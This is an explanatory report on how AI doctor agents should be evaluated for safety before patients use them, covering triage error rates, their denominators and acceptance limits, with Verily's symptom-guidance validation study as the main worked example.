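# Safety and reliability of AI doctor agents: what evaluation must establish before patients use them

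## What AI doctor agents do and what there is to test

An AI doctor agent is a conversational AI system that takes a patient's history and then gives advice, makes a referral or takes an action such as prescribing. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies. Some of these agents already serve the public. Amazon says its Health AI offers round-the-clock guidance on symptoms and possible treatments, and can help patients book appointments, renew medicines and choose between a virtual visit, an in-person appointment and urgent care. The company offered it first to members of its One Medical clinics and then to US consumers generally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*.

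The word "agent" refers to the design of the whole system. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a system as an agent only if it did more than produce a single answer, such as working in steps where one output shapes the next, calling outside tools or databases, or keeping a memory of the task. A system that asks about a symptom, stores the reply and uses it to choose the next question meets this definition, while a general chatbot answering one medical question does not.

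### One consultation, step by step

Suppose a 62-year-old woman opens an app, types that she has had indigestion since the morning, and asks for something to treat it. Indigestion is her own diagnosis. An agent that accepts it makes a mistake at the first message, because it will ask about meals and antacids without checking for other causes of her symptoms.

The agent then asks questions. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system from Google, does this without a fixed script. AMIE maintains a summary of the patient, a list of possible causes, a list of missing facts and a draft plan, and it generates its questions from the two lists. For this patient, the missing facts might be whether she is sweating or short of breath. Either would be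 a red flag, meaning a symptom, sign or fact in the history that makes a dangerous condition likely enough to need prompt care. The error to test for at this step is failing to ask about such a symptom, since she may never mention it unprompted and the agent's advice can read just as fluently without it.

The working list of possible causes, which clinicians call the differential diagnosis, should include a heart attack as well as reflux and gallstones. An agent can leave the heart attack off, or settle on reflux early and then ask only about reflux. To guard against this, AMIE has a separate phase in which it asks further questions to tell the possible causes apart, summarises its understanding for the patient and invites corrections.

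Next the agent assigns a level of care, which is how soon and where the patient should be seen. Advising a less urgent level than the correct one is undertriage, and advising a more urgent one is overtriage. An appointment next week would be undertriage for this woman if she is sweating and breathless. The scale varies between tests. The symptom-guidance product of the health company Verily chooses among three levels (immediate care, nonurgent follow-up, care at home), whereas *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a test from Amazon for patient-facing agents, uses five. Some errors on the five-level scale would not count as errors on the three-level one, so undertriage rates from the two are hard to compare.

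An agent can recommend the right level of care and still give bad advice. Vatanparvar and colleagues found that some agents recognised suicidal thinking in a simulated patient but didn't give the crisis line number. A weak model in the same test told patients to stop a prescribed medicine at once, without mentioning that they should check with the prescriber.

The last step is handover to a clinician, either at the planned end of the conversation or when the agent has to stop deciding and pass the case on, which is known as deferral. For example, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion Health's prescription-renewal agent to defer if it detects suicidality, mania, severe adverse effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. An agent can miss such a trigger. It can also hand over on time but write a note that records "reflux" and omits the patient's sweating,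 and a clinician who reads only the note will repeat the agent's mistake.

These errors affect later steps. If the agent never asked about breathlessness, the causes it lists and the level of care it recommends may be reasonable given the information it had, but still wrong for the patient. A test that scores only the final advice will detect the failure but not show which step caused it.

### Four kinds of product, and the general chatbots

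Products differ mainly in what happens to the result of the conversation. Symptom guidance products give it to the patient, who decides alone what to do. Verily's Personal Health Assistant, a phone app for adults, recommends one of three levels of care. In less urgent cases, it also gives possible conditions, self-care instructions and signs that should prompt a visit. No clinician reads the recommendation before the patient does, so a patient told to seek less urgent care than they need may have no other safeguard.

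History-taking before a visit leaves the decision to a clinician who was going to see the patient anyway. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, 100 adults chatted with AMIE before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic, and the clinicians received the transcript and a summary. Staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and a physician watched every chat live, which may not happen outside a study. AMIE also presented possible diagnoses to the patients up to five days before the appointment, which is long enough for a falsely reassured patient to get worse. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) evaluated a related agent, whose tasks included gathering context and setting the patient's expectations for the visit.

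A stricter arrangement puts a clinician between the agent's advice and the patient. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built a version of AMIE that takes the history but must not give individualised medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or management recommendation tailored to that person. The agent then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician edits both and either authorises the message or follows up with the patient directly. Testing needs to include the physician, because this arrangement protects patients only if the physician catches the agent's errors.

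Other agents book, refer or prescribe. One in Utah, from the company Doctronic, renews medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. It may not start new prescriptions, alter treatment or handle controlled substances. About three months after launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nolla Health's agent issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, every day. After that stage, physicians review a weekly sample. The same software therefore moves from clinician-reviewed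 advice to independent prescribing after patient 100, and evidence from the first stage does not automatically cover the second.

Many people also take health questions to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and OpenAI offers a dedicated version, ChatGPT Health. Ruani's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for table salt. ChatGPT suggested sodium bromide, and weeks later he was in hospital with bromide poisoning. When his clinicians repeated the question, it suggested bromide again, without a warning. One case cannot give a rate of harm, but this one illustrates why general chatbots are hard to test. They have no narrow intended use (the maker's statement of what a product does, for whom and in what setting, on which its legal status depends), so nobody has defined which patients and questions a fair test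 should contain.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering whether patient-facing functions carry more risk than tools for clinicians, because patients may be less able to judge the output. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), the agency also asks about systems that become more directive as a conversation goes on. Such a system may start by informing a patient and later tell her what to do.

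### Safety, reliability and accuracy

ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971* contrasts this with the everyday idea of freedom from all risk. No device is free of all risk, so someone has to decide how much risk of harm is acceptable, and they cannot do that from a test result alone.

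Reliability means performing as required, without failure, over a given period and under given conditions, according to an international standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). For a doctor agent, the conditions include patients who are frightened, vague or in a hurry. Accuracy is how close results come to the true values or to "the values accepted as being true". In medicine the comparison is mostly with accepted values, because the correct level of care for a patient is often a matter of professional judgement.

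An agent can be accurate and reliable without being safe. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe two hypothetical agents that receive the same patient and operate the booking tools correctly. One books the appointment without asking how severe the symptoms are. The other asks first, notices a risk of interaction with the patient's medicines and moves the patient to an urgent video or phone consultation. The first agent's booking is accurate, and the agent is reliable if it books that way every time, but it is not safe. The ten real models they tested also did better at completing tasks than at triage. Every model passed on task completion in at least 93% of conversations, while pass rates for triage quality ranged from 32% to 88%.

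Nolla Health reports that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its agent's treatment recommendations in real cases. This figure measures accuracy, taking the clinicians' opinion as correct. What it means for safety depends on the remaining cases, in which the agent could have recommended a cream that is a little too weak or one that the patient should not use while pregnant.

### What a test is made of

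Most evaluations use the same few materials, and Patwardhan (2026) used nearly all of them to test Verily's product in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*. Testing starts with a vignette, a written patient case that gives age, history, medicines and the main symptom in the patient's own words. Verily generated 800 vignettes with the help of a language model, based on a published handbook that nurses use for telephone triage.

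In the study, a language model simulated the patient in each vignette and revealed facts only when asked. The agent therefore had to gather information by asking questions, though it started with some structured background, such as allergies and recent diagnoses. Actors can also play the patient, as they did in the study by Vedadi and colleagues.

The reference standard is the answer that counts as correct. Verily's came from five physicians per case, who each chose a level of care without seeing the agent's output. The most common choice became the standard, and ties generally went to the more urgent level. Resolving ties towards the less urgent level instead, with the same votes, reduced the number of urgent cases from 406 to 393.

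Many qualities of a conversation have no single correct answer, so testers write a scoring rubric (a list of criteria with a scale) to assess them. The rubric in *PatientAgentBench* has 102 criteria in six groups, including clinical safety, triage and communication. Each group receives a score from 1 to 5, and 3 is a pass. Some failures, such as missing the symptoms of an emergency, force a score of 1 for safety even if the rest of the conversation was good. Two language models score the conversations, and clinicians checked a sample of their scores.

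Finally, the tester needs a locked configuration, a fixed version of the whole product to which the results apply. Verily locked its version before the test. That version ran on a small OpenAI model from March 2026 and took medical history from typed fields, because it did not include the planned retrieval of patients' records. The test therefore did not measure how the product performs when it has to find and summarise real records.

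### Why the foundation model is the wrong thing to test

A foundation model is the general-purpose language model that a product is built on, often made by another company. In the Boston study, AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with no additional medical training. AMIE added instructions, phases and running notes so that the model could take a patient's history. Vedadi and colleagues' version adds a second agent that checks every reply for individualised advice before the patient sees it. Nolla's system can select only from preapproved treatments, even if its model would propose others. Testing the model alone would miss these safeguards and could make the product look more dangerous than it is.

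It could also make the product look safer than it is. In *PatientAgentBench*, a scheduling tool sometimes returned the nearest free slot instead of the one the patient wanted. Agents confirmed that slot without checking it, a fault that no exam of medical knowledge would reveal.

The choice of model still matters a lot. Vatanparvar and colleagues gave all ten models the same instructions and tools, so the wide differences in triage came from the models. The instructions were deliberately minimal, and a company that required its agent to ask about severity before every booking might get better results from the same model. An agent's maker therefore cannot rely on the model developer's test scores, or assume that its own scores will still hold after it changes models.

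### From symptom checkers to consultations

The first symptom checkers followed rules, taking the patient through branching questions to a fixed set of outcomes. A 2015 audit of 23 of them in the medical journal *BMJ*, summarised by the limbic, found that they listed the right diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and gave appropriate triage advice in 57%. Triage was better for emergencies (80%) than for conditions that patients could manage at home (33%). Researchers first tested language models on medical exam questions, and the models came to match or exceed expert scores. But an exam question supplies the relevant facts, usually in medical vocabulary, and lists the correct answer among the options. In January 2025 Harvard Medical School reported on CRAFT-MD, a test that removed these aids by having four models of the time question a simulated patient, using 2,000 vignettes. All four did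 well on exam-style questions but worse in conversation, where they often failed to ask for pertinent history. Researchers then tested multi-turn consultations, in which AMIE matched or outperformed primary care physicians on diagnosis with simulated patients, and later agents with tools. Newer models are much stronger, yet the best in *PatientAgentBench* still fell short on triage in 12% of conversations. High exam scores could not have revealed this, because exams don't test whether a model finds out facts it hasn't been given, such as that a woman with indigestion is also sweating.

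## Recognising emergencies: undertriage and overtriage

An AI doctor agent cannot treat an emergency, only recognise one and send the patient to people who can. To do this it relies on red flags, which are findings that justify urgent examination but don't establish a diagnosis. The 62-year-old woman with indigestion may be sweating for a harmless reason, but the chance of a heart attack is high enough that someone should examine her now.

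Some red flags are much more obvious than others. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), a study of conversations between triage nurses and patients, sorts them into categories ranging from threats to life that have already begun, such as heavy bleeding, through signs of stroke, sepsis or suicidal thinking, to vague warnings such as intermittent dizziness. Dangerous vital signs form a separate category. An agent on a phone usually has no pulse or blood pressure reading, so it has to rely on what the patient tells it.

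### The error rates and their denominators

A tester finds undertriage and overtriage by comparing the agent's level of care with the reference standard. Turning the counts into rates requires a denominator, and the choice can change the result several times over. Patwardhan used three rates to validate Verily's Personal Health Assistant:

- **Urgent undertriage** = urgent cases that the agent placed at a lower level ÷ all urgent cases
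- **Nonurgent undertriage** = nonurgent cases that the agent placed at self-care ÷ all nonurgent cases
- **Overtriage** = nonurgent and self-care cases that the agent placed at a higher level ÷ all nonurgent and self-care cases

A case is "urgent" here if the physicians judged it so, whatever the agent recommended. The urgent undertriage rate is therefore the share of true emergencies that the agent misses, or 100% minus its sensitivity. An agent with a sensitivity of 93% has an urgent undertriage rate of 7%.

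Other testers calculate undertriage as a share of all cases, which can make the same agent look much safer. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two triage tools based on language models with the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent, using 10,030 emergency department cases. The better tool undertriaged 13.1% of all cases but 67.1% of those at level 1. The denominator of the 13.1% figure includes thousands of patients who were never in much danger, and patients at level 5 cannot be undertriaged because there is no lower level to assign.

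Nearly all the errors behind the 67.1% figure were by one level, and only 1.9% of the level 1 patients were placed two or more levels too low. In a hospital waiting room, the difference between levels 1 and 2 can decide who sees a doctor first, but the same error might change nothing for a patient at home, because both levels would normally mean going to an emergency department.

Studies also define undertriage differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four studies of older, rule-based tools and found undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The study with the lowest rate counted only missed urgent cases with potential for harm. The study with the highest rate, from Finland, counted 151 of 877 patients as undertriaged but still reported that 97.6% of triage was safe, because it classed some advice that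 was less cautious than the nurse's as safe. Comparing the undertriage rates alone could therefore rank these tools in the wrong order.

### The right place with the wrong disease

Triage accuracy is separate from diagnostic accuracy. If the woman with indigestion is having a heart attack and the agent tells her to call an ambulance because she may have a blood clot in the lung, its diagnosis is wrong but it has recommended the right level of care. The ambulance crew and the hospital can correct the diagnosis. According to *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, reviews of symptom checkers have usually found triage accuracy to be higher than diagnostic accuracy. One likely reason is that many diseases require the same level of care.

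Listing an appropriate condition but sending the patient to the wrong level of care is more dangerous than the reverse, and Verily's results contain examples. Physicians reviewed the agent's lists of five possible conditions in the 377 cases that it did not send to immediate care. In 376 of them, a majority agreed that at least one condition was clinically appropriate. But the 377 cases include all 28 urgent cases that the agent missed, so in at least 27 of those 28, it listed a condition that most physicians considered appropriate and still sent the patient to the wrong level of care.

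That measure of diagnosis is also lenient, because the physicians saw the agent's list before judging it and one suitable entry out of five was enough. Patwardhan found that the agent's lists contained 42% of the conditions that physicians had written down independently.

### Verily's validation study

Patwardhan's study is a useful example because it reports the whole pattern of errors and tests them against limits fixed in advance. Removing duplicates and two patients under 18 left 772 of the 800 synthetic cases. The physicians, who practised emergency or internal medicine, judged two of these impossible to classify. A three-by-three table sorts the other 770 by the physicians' verdict (rows) and the agent's advice (columns).

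| Physicians' verdict | Agent: immediate care | Agent: nonurgent follow-up | Agent: self-care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 378 | 27 | 1 | 406 |
| Nonurgent | 17 | 232 | 56 | 305 |
| Self-care | 0 | 23 | 36 | 59 |

The agent agreed with the panel in 646 of the 770 cases, or 84%. That single figure gives no idea of the direction of the errors, for which the three rates are needed:

| Error | Count | Rate | 95% interval | Limit set in advance | Met? |
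|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent undertriage | 28 of 406 | 6.9% | 4.6% to 9.8% | below 5% | No |
| Nonurgent undertriage | 56 of 305 | 18.4% | 14.2% to 23.2% | below 15% | No |
| Overtriage | 40 of 364 | 11.0% | 8.0% to 14.7% | below 30% | Yes |

The agent erred towards too little care. Its overtriage was well below the limit, so a more cautious version might have missed fewer emergencies and stayed within the limit even with more overtriage. Of the 28 urgent cases it missed, it advised a nonurgent appointment in 27 and self-care in one. Patients advised to book an appointment might at least see a clinician, though perhaps days too late.

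In 23 of the 40 overtriage cases, the agent recommended an ordinary appointment to someone who could have stayed at home. It sent only 17 patients to immediate care unnecessarily, none of them from the self-care group.

Two features of Verily's study design affect what counts as a miss. Its top level covers both emergency departments and other urgent care settings, so sending a stroke patient to a walk-in clinic counts the same as sending them to hospital. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* used a narrower top level, "Call 911 or go directly to the emergency room". The physicians in Verily's study also read the full vignette, while the agent had only the conversation and some structured background, so the physicians could see a red flag that the agent never asked about. This is a fair test of safety, because the patient's danger doesn't depend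 on what the agent asked.

Verily announced symptom assessment as a beta feature of its app in March 2026, before the study came out in August. It is unclear whether beta users have had the version Patwardhan tested. He concluded that the product needed further refinement and a study with real users before broader clinical use.

### Why the whole interval must fall below the limit

The rate in a test is an estimate, and another 406 urgent cases of the same kind would probably have produced slightly more or fewer than 28 misses. The 95% interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, here 4.6% to 9.8%. Before the analysis, Verily set the rule that the upper end of the interval had to fall below the limit.

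This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under a looser rule based only on the observed rate, 20 misses in 406 cases (4.9%) would pass, although the true rate could be as high as about 7.5%. The uncertainty is greater in small tests. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* included five emergency vignettes, and ChatGPT and Gemini each sent all five to the emergency department. A perfect score on five cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 52%. An agent with no misses would need to be tested on at least 72 urgent cases to show a rate below 5% under Verily's rule.

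Verily's agent could have missed at most 11 of the 406 cases and still passed. The rule allows a 2.5% chance of passing an agent whose true miss rate is exactly 5%. Such an agent would miss about 20 cases on average. Under the binomial distribution, it would have a 1.6% chance of missing 11 or fewer and a 3.1% chance of missing 12 or fewer, so 12 misses would have failed. Eleven misses is a rate of 2.7%. Verily's agent missed 28, so it was much further from passing than a comparison of its 6.9% miss rate with the 5% limit suggests.

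In a test of this size, an agent with a true miss rate of 3%, well inside the limit, would fail more often than it passed. Patwardhan estimated beforehand that the study had about a 71% chance of success on all three rates under its planning assumptions. A company can improve its agent's chance of passing by testing more cases. With 4,060 urgent cases instead of 406, an agent could pass with an observed miss rate of about 4.3%.

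The interval for urgent undertriage runs from 4.6% to 9.8%, so Verily's study did not establish whether the true rate is above or below 5%. The result still fails under the rule, which requires evidence that the rate is below 5%. The interval accounts only for chance variation among similar cases. If synthetic patients are easier than real ones, the true rate in use could exceed 9.8%, and testing more synthetic patients would not reveal this.

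### Where the 5% limit came from

Patwardhan writes that there is no authoritative consensus on acceptable error rates for remote symptom guidance in adults. Alamoudi and colleagues likewise say that patient triage in primary care lacks agreed evidence thresholds. Verily therefore based its 5% limit partly on *Safety and effectiveness of remote pre-hospital triage*, an evidence review for the Irish government by Burns, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024). The reviewers had taken the figure from guidance on serious injuries because they found "little other guidance in the literature" on how to interpret the results of general triage services.

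The original is the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014), which concerns ambulance crews choosing between a specialist trauma centre and another hospital. It gives two undertriage targets, depending on who counts as undertriaged. The target is 1% or less if the measure counts patients who went to the wrong hospital and died of potentially preventable causes. If it counts patients who went to the wrong hospital with an injury score of 16 or more, an acceptable rate "could be as high as 5 percent". For overtriage, it gives 25% to 35%.

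The trauma guidance is a weak justification for Verily's limit. An agent can't examine the patient or take vital signs as an ambulance crew can, which might justify a looser limit. But the consequences of a miss are a reason for a stricter one, because an undertriaged trauma patient still arrives at a hospital, whereas a patient undertriaged by an agent may stay at home. It isn't clear how these differences balance out, and the trauma guidance wasn't meant to settle that. The figure has doubtful support even for injuries. Jammula, Bradburn and colleagues (2018), in *The magic number*, note that the College provides "limited rationale" for it.

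The College's and Verily's rates also aren't directly comparable, because they use different denominators. The College calculates overtriage as a share of the patients whom crews sent to the trauma centre, while Verily calculates it as a share of the patients who did not need urgent care. By the College's method, Verily's agent had an overtriage rate of 17 out of 395, or 4.3%, instead of 11.0%. One of the College's methods for undertriage divides the missed patients by everyone who did not get the highest level of response, which would give Verily's agent a rate of 28 out of 375, or 7.5%. Burns and colleagues raised the same objection to their own comparison with a Danish telephone service, which had calculated its rates as shares of all calls.

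Patwardhan justified the 15% limit for nonurgent undertriage by the lower immediate risk and by the wide range of rates in published studies. Of these, only the lower risk is a good reason for a looser limit, because poor results from other services don't make an error more acceptable to the patient.

An alternative is to ask how well people do the same job. The figures are not reassuring, and they are hard to compare with a 5% limit. Burns and colleagues studied calls to NHS 111, the English telephone service, in one region. Among callers directed to a lower level of care than an emergency department, 4.2% were admitted to hospital within three days, and 9.6% went to an emergency department within two days with a problem that staff did not class as nonurgent. In a study of Dutch out-of-hours services, telephone triage had a sensitivity of 78.5% for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions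 that includes heart attacks. *A Systematic Review And Best-fit Framework Synthesis Of Contributory Factors* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 46% to 97% of telephone triage calls were safe, with lower rates for more urgent symptoms.

These comparisons suggest that 5% is a demanding target for triage without an examination, but they do not show that it is the right one. Real services also compare their advice with what later happened to the caller, including illness that nobody could have detected during the call, while Verily's panel judged each case on the information it had. A fair comparison would give the agent and experienced triage nurses the same cases and the same chance to ask questions.

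### Cases on which the physicians disagreed

Urgent undertriage fell from 6.9% to 1.0% (3 of 312) when Patwardhan counted only the cases on which all five physicians agreed. The interval for those cases, 0.2% to 2.8%, would have met the limit easily. The other 25 misses were in cases on which the physicians did not all agree.

| Physicians' votes on urgent cases | Missed by the agent | Rate |
|---|---|---|
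| All agreed on urgent | 3 of 312 | 1% |
| Divided, with urgent ahead | 19 of 81 | 23% |
| Tied, and resolved to urgent by rule | 6 of 13 | 46% |

The agent missed more cases as the physicians' agreement weakened, possibly because the unanimous cases were clearer. Almost any competent agent will recognise crushing chest pain in an older smoker as an emergency. In a divided case, the features that led two physicians to choose a routine appointment might also have influenced the agent.

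Another explanation is that the physicians who set the reference standard disagree. If three vote for urgent and two for nonurgent, the case counts as urgent, and an agent that calls it nonurgent is marked wrong even though two experienced doctors agree with it. When Patwardhan calculated error rates against each reviewer separately, they ranged from 0% to 16% for urgent undertriage and from 0% to 41% for nonurgent undertriage. A study with one or two physicians per case could therefore have passed or failed the same agent depending on which physicians it used.

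Misses in divided cases can still matter. A split vote means only that the doctors could not tell from the information they had whether the condition was dangerous, and a real patient with the same symptoms might have a dangerous one. That uncertainty is usually a reason to examine the patient. Many people will consult an agent because they can't tell whether their symptoms are serious, so its advice may matter most in borderline cases. However, the study cannot show whether the majority or the minority was right, because synthetic patients have no later outcome.

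The tie rule has a smaller effect than the disagreement between doctors. When Patwardhan resolved ties towards the lower level instead, urgent undertriage was 22 of 393, or 5.6%, and overtriage rose to 13.8%. The agent still failed on both kinds of undertriage. A company has good reason to report the unanimous cases separately, since disagreement between doctors can't explain the agent's errors on them. But 1% is not the agent's overall miss rate, because real patients will include cases on which doctors disagree.

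### A million consultations

Verily deliberately made more than half of its test cases urgent so that it could measure the miss rate with some precision. Most services would see a much smaller share of urgent cases. The following illustrative calculation applies the study's error rates to a million consultations, of which 2% are urgent. It keeps the study's mix of nonurgent and self-care cases among the other patients.

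Then 20,000 patients need urgent care and 980,000 do not. At 28 misses per 406 urgent cases, the agent would miss about 1,380 of the urgent patients, or between 920 and 1,960 across the interval. At 17 errors per 364 non-urgent cases, it would send about 45,800 of the non-urgent patients to immediate care. The full overtriage rate of 11.0% would overstate this number, because most of those errors led to an ordinary appointment.

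| | Agent: immediate care | Agent: less urgent care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 18,621 | 1,379 | 20,000 |
| Not urgent | 45,769 | 934,231 | 980,000 |
| Total | 64,390 | 935,610 | 1,000,000 |

In the study, 4% of the patients whom the agent sent to immediate care did not need it. In this population, the figure is 71% with the same agent and error rates, because non-urgent patients now outnumber urgent ones by 49 to 1. As the American College of Surgeons calculates overtriage, the agent would go from far below the 25% to 35% range to about twice its upper end. Undertriage by the College's matrix would drop to 0.15%, far below the 5% limit. If a limit is quoted without its denominator, these figures could be used to call the agent either excellent or unacceptable.

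Patients also do not always follow triage advice. In the NHS 111 data that Burns and colleagues describe, 69.3% of callers directed to an emergency department went. At that rate, the 45,800 needless recommendations would lead to about 31,700 needless visits. Some of the missed patients would go to hospital despite the advice, as did 10.8% of the NHS 111 callers directed elsewhere.

The share of urgent patients is the most uncertain number in the calculation. If it were 10%, the agent would miss about 6,900 emergencies, while needless emergency advice would fall only slightly, to about 42,000 cases. The miss rate could also change with the mix of conditions among urgent patients, as Patwardhan points out. In the Verily test, 142 of the 406 urgent cases were neurologic, such as headache or weakness, and only eight concerned mental health. Heerschap and colleagues found that the better tool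 in their study undertriaged 26.3% of acute neurological complaints, twice its overall rate, so a service with a different mix from Verily's should expect a different number of misses.

### How to weigh the two errors, and who should decide

An agent that sends everyone to hospital has no undertriage, but in the example above it would send 980,000 people to an emergency department unnecessarily. If the agent never recommended urgent care, it would have no overtriage and would miss all 20,000 emergencies. Neither rate can be interpreted without the other, so a company that reports only undertriage has not shown how well its agent recognises emergencies.

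Between the extremes, the right balance depends on how bad each error is. Suppose that one missed emergency is as bad as *k* needless emergency visits. If a patient has a probability *p* of having an emergency, sending her to hospital is better when *p* × *k* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/(*k* + 1). The agent should therefore send anyone whose chance of an emergency is above about 5% if *k* = 20, or above about 1% if *k* = 100.

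We can use the same weight to rank whole agents. In the illustrative population, if every patient follows the advice, Verily's agent does better than sending everyone to hospital as long as a missed emergency counts for less than about 680 needless visits, and better than sending nobody as long as it counts for more than about 2.5. Most people would probably choose a weight between those numbers, but the range is very wide, and people could reasonably disagree within it about whether the agent should be more cautious.

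Published work mostly treats undertriage as the worse error. Burns (2025), in *HRB reports on remote pre-hospital triage*, describes undertriage as an indicator of safety and overtriage as an indicator of effectiveness. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* similarly contrasts the delays to life-saving treatment from undertriage with the greater use of health services from overtriage. Heerschap and colleagues built this preference into one of their scores, which accepts a prediction one level too urgent but not one level too low. Under this rule, their better tool's score rose from 57.5% to 86.1%.

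Overtriage can still harm patients. An overview of trauma teams from the American Association for the Surgery of Trauma cites a study that put the cost of overtriage at more than $130 million, and warns that too many patients without major injuries can leave a system unable to care for the others. Needless visits also bring tests with risks of their own. In *Despite excessive testing for low-risk chest pain*, the emergency physician Tomaszewski explains why hospitals accept that 1% to 2% of the chest pain patients they discharge will have a heart attack or die within 30 days. He argues that trying to catch every case would raise costs, incidental findings and harm beyond an acceptable level. A fixed *k* is therefore a simplification, because each needless visit does more harm as a department becomes more crowded.

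The trade-off applies most strictly when a single agent is made more or less cautious. A better agent can reduce one error while barely increasing the other. Heerschap and colleagues compared two tools, one that relied on a prompted language model and one that added triage rules. The tool without the added rules had 16.7 percentage points less undertriage and only 2.1 points more overtriage. A company that defends a high miss rate as necessary to avoid needless visits should have to show that it could not have reduced both errors.

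Verily chose the limits, paid for the study and employed all its authors. It set the limits before seeing the results, which is much better than choosing them afterwards, and it published a failure. But both kinds of error mostly harm people outside the company. Patients suffer from missed emergencies, and needless visits burden emergency departments and other patients. The trauma guidance makes the trauma system as a whole, which has to deal with both errors, responsible for setting and monitoring acceptable rates. The closest equivalent for AI agents is a health service or public regulator, which should ask patients as well as emergency clinicians how they would weigh the two errors. Statisticians can't derive the limit from the data, but they can test whether an agent meets it once it has been set.

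### Slow-building emergencies and patients who play symptoms down

Some emergencies do not look like emergencies when the conversation starts. Appendicitis can begin as a vague stomach ache, and sepsis as fever and tiredness, so advice to wait may be right at first but dangerous two days later. A test that assigns one correct level of care to each case covers only a single moment, so it cannot show whether the agent would change its advice as the illness developed.

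*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* reports that language models fixed on the chief complaint, the patient's opening statement of the problem, and failed to make proper use of evidence that came later in the conversation. If this happened to the woman with indigestion, she would mention sweating when answering the agent's sixth question, and the agent would still treat her for indigestion.

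Verily's test included cases in which the urgency became clear only through questioning, but few in some of the groups where slowly developing illnesses would appear. Only seven urgent cases had general symptoms such as fever, chills or fatigue as the main complaint. Even if the agent had caught all seven, its true miss rate for such patients could have been as high as 41%. A better test would present the same illness at several stages, have physicians mark the earliest stage at which the patient needs urgent care, and measure how long after that the agent recommends it.

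Until the agent recommends urgent care, the patient depends on its advice about what to watch for. Physicians agreed with Verily's instructions on when to seek further help in 93.9% of their ratings. Those ratings came from the cases that the agent had not sent to immediate care, including the 28 it missed. For a patient in one of those missed cases, a clear warning about breathlessness might be the last safeguard, but it works only if the patient notices the symptom and acts on it.

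Emergencies are harder to recognise when patients play down their symptoms, because part of the evidence is false or missing. A woman with chest pressure may call it "a bit of wind" or mention that her husband thinks it's nothing. Earlier research has found that reassurance from family or friends can lead a model to give less urgent advice. An agent should give weight to her description of the pressure but little to her husband's opinion, which is weak evidence about her heart.

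Misleading cases therefore need a separate score. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) divided its 50 vignettes into high-risk cases, borderline cases and atypical cases with misleading cues, so a tester could see whether a model did well only on the straightforward ones. Simulated patients present another obstacle. Verily's gave answers that matched the written case, but a real patient may say no when the agent asks about chest pain because she thinks of what she feels as pressure.

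## Asking the right questions: completeness of information gathering

An agent can't act on a red flag it hasn't learned about, and patients often don't know which facts matter. Completeness of information gathering is the degree to which an agent obtains the facts it needs for a safe decision before it decides. Vatanparvar and colleagues found that agents tended to ask too few questions, but the number of questions is a poor measure of whether an agent asked the right ones.

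### A full checklist and a missing fact

One measure of completeness is checklist coverage, the share of items on a list that the agent obtained. A common list is OLDCARTS, a mnemonic from clinical teaching for the eight things to find out about a symptom. A stricter measure is whether the agent obtained every decisive fact. A fact is decisive if at least one plausible answer would change the level of care or the action the agent recommends.

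An agent can do perfectly on the checklist and still miss a decisive fact. Suppose a 74-year-old man writes that he knocked his head on a cupboard door and has a headache. The agent works through OLDCARTS:

| Item | His answer |
|---|---|
| Onset | This morning, just after the knock |
| Location | Above the right ear |
| Duration | Four hours so far |
| Character | Dull ache |
| Aggravating and alleviating factors | Worse on bending down, better after paracetamol |
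| Radiation (whether it spreads) | No |
| Timing | Constant |
| Severity | 3 out of 10 |

The agent asks about all eight OLDCARTS items. The man's answers describe a mild headache after a minor bump to the head, so the agent advises rest at home. But he takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat. The drug makes bleeding inside the skull more likely after a head injury, and such a bleed can begin with mild symptoms. He doesn't mention the drug because he thinks of it as his heart tablet, and OLDCARTS has no item for medicines because it describes only the symptom.

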